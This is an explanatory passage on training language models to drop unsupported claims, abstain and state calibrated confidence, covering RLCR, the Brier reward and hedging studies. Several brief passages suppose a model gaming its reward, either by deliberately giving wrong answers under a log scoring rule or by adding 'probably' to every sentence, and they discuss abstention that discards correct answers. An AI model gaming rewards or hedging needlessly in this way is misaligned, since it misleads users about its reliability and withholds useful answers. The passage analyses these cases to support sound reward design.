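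With a suitable penalty, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, left out mostly unsupported claims. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, with unsupported claims falling from about 21 to 5 and correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 54.7 to 53.9, compared with 42.2 after training with a VeriScore reward.

The model also learned to abstain. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time when told it could say "I don't know". The share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while the share of right ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before, so the training had not erased its factual knowledge.

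Later tests of the same reward were less encouraging. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with the all-or-nothing reward and with a VeriScore reward. They measured F1 over five sets of questions:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Abstention training | 30.2 | 24.2 |
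| Reliability labels | 69.1 | 71.8 |

On Qwen3-8B, neither reward changed F1 much. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier gains, because F1 also depends on the number of supported claims, so removing false claims raises it less than it raises precision. Training the models to decline when they were likely to be wrong cut the scores by more than half. Declining to answer at all is a poor fit for long answers because it discards the correct claims along with the false ones.

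The last row shows Luo and colleagues' own method. They checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then edited the final answer to remove or soften anything that depended on an unreliable step. The model learned to produce the labels and the edited answer together, so it needs no checker when someone uses it.

The gain over the original model grew from 2.6 points for Qwen3-4B to 5.6 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers found that smaller models were often poor at judging their own reliability, and that further training from a stronger model helped. But removing doubtful claims doesn't help a reader identify which of the remaining claims are doubtful.

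### Why an honest probability earns the most

Instead of removing every doubtful answer, a developer can train the model to say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

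$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
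| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model earns most by stating 70%. This holds for any true probability $p$, because the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, and any other value of $q$ lowers the reward. Understating confidence by 20 points lowers it as much as overstating it by 20, so hedging everything is not a safe strategy. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

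Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence has that second property. If the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. A model less than about 65% sure of its answer would therefore do better by deliberately giving a wrong one.

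Penalizing wrong guesses encourages a model to abstain when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. The Brier reward teaches it to report its confidence, so a doctor and a quiz player can apply different thresholds to the same answer.

### What happened to confidence on new topics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics:

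| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar questions** | | | |
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other datasets** | | | |
| Original model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After the model was trained for correctness alone, its stated confidence was useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what we would expect if it gave a confidence of about 100% for every answer and 63% of its answers were right. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point.

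On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's confidence ranked answers almost as well as before, but its calibration error rose to 0.21. A confidence threshold chosen on familiar questions could therefore fail on new ones.

Even on similar questions, low calibration error makes the result look better than it is. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer would have given a calibration error of about zero and a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR (lower is better). The model learned something about which answers were doubtful but was still far from reliable at identifying them.

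RLCR also worked on mathematics, where calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 under the ordinary reward. In one version, the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis from DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped significantly. They suspect the preliminary training erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

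### Training the words

A number such as 70% is easy to score, but most answers use words to express confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe two attempts to make such wording better calibrated. In 2024 Band and colleagues proposed "linguistic calibration" for long answers, which means judging a statement of confidence by whether it helps people make calibrated predictions. If "She probably won the prize in 1903" leaves readers 70% confident in the date, such statements should be right about 70% of the time. Because this definition depends on what readers conclude, a hedge that everyone ignores would count as a failure.

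Eikema and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model to match its wording to its own uncertainty. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that the method improved the calibration of hedges. However, a model trained this way would still state an error firmly if it made that error consistently.

A model may learn to over-hedge if the reward penalises confident errors but not unnecessary doubt. Suppose the model loses a point for a false claim stated plainly but nothing for a hedged one, and true claims get the same reward either way. The model could then add "probably" to every sentence without losing any reward, and the word would predict errors no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Using the Brier rule to score what readers believe would avoid this, because doubt about a true claim would also lower the reward.

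Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a phrase can shift between datasets, so a model trained to hedge well on one topic would need separate tests on others. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research in which experts and the public interpreted probability words differently. Numbers are an imperfect substitute because many people misread them, and Liu and Cohan cite several studies in which wording helped people judge a model's credibility better than numbers did.

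### Frontier models and human readers

In all the experiments on length, facts and numerical confidence described here, the trained models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters. Some of the researchers used frontier models as tools. For example, Luo and colleagues used GPT-5 to edit training answers, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers. Liu and Cohan, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, included frontier models in their tests of wording, but neither team trained those models to do better.

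The effects may not be the same size in frontier models. A frontier model has learned more facts, so a precision reward may remove fewer of its claims. It may also be better at estimating its own reliability. Luo and colleagues' larger models gained more, which suggests this, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence.

The evidence about human readers is also limited. The students who compared ODIN's answers judged quality, not truth. RLCR made stated confidence more informative, but AUROC and calibration error compare that confidence with whether the answers were correct, not with what a reader believes. That difference matters because the readers Steyvers and colleagues tested separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the models' internal probabilities did.

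Researchers could test this directly by showing readers answers from the same model before and after training, without telling them which is which, and asking how likely each answer is to be right. The questions should cover both familiar and unfamiliar topics. If the training has made style informative, the AUROC of readers' estimates should rise even on questions where both versions give the same answer, because only the wording would differ.
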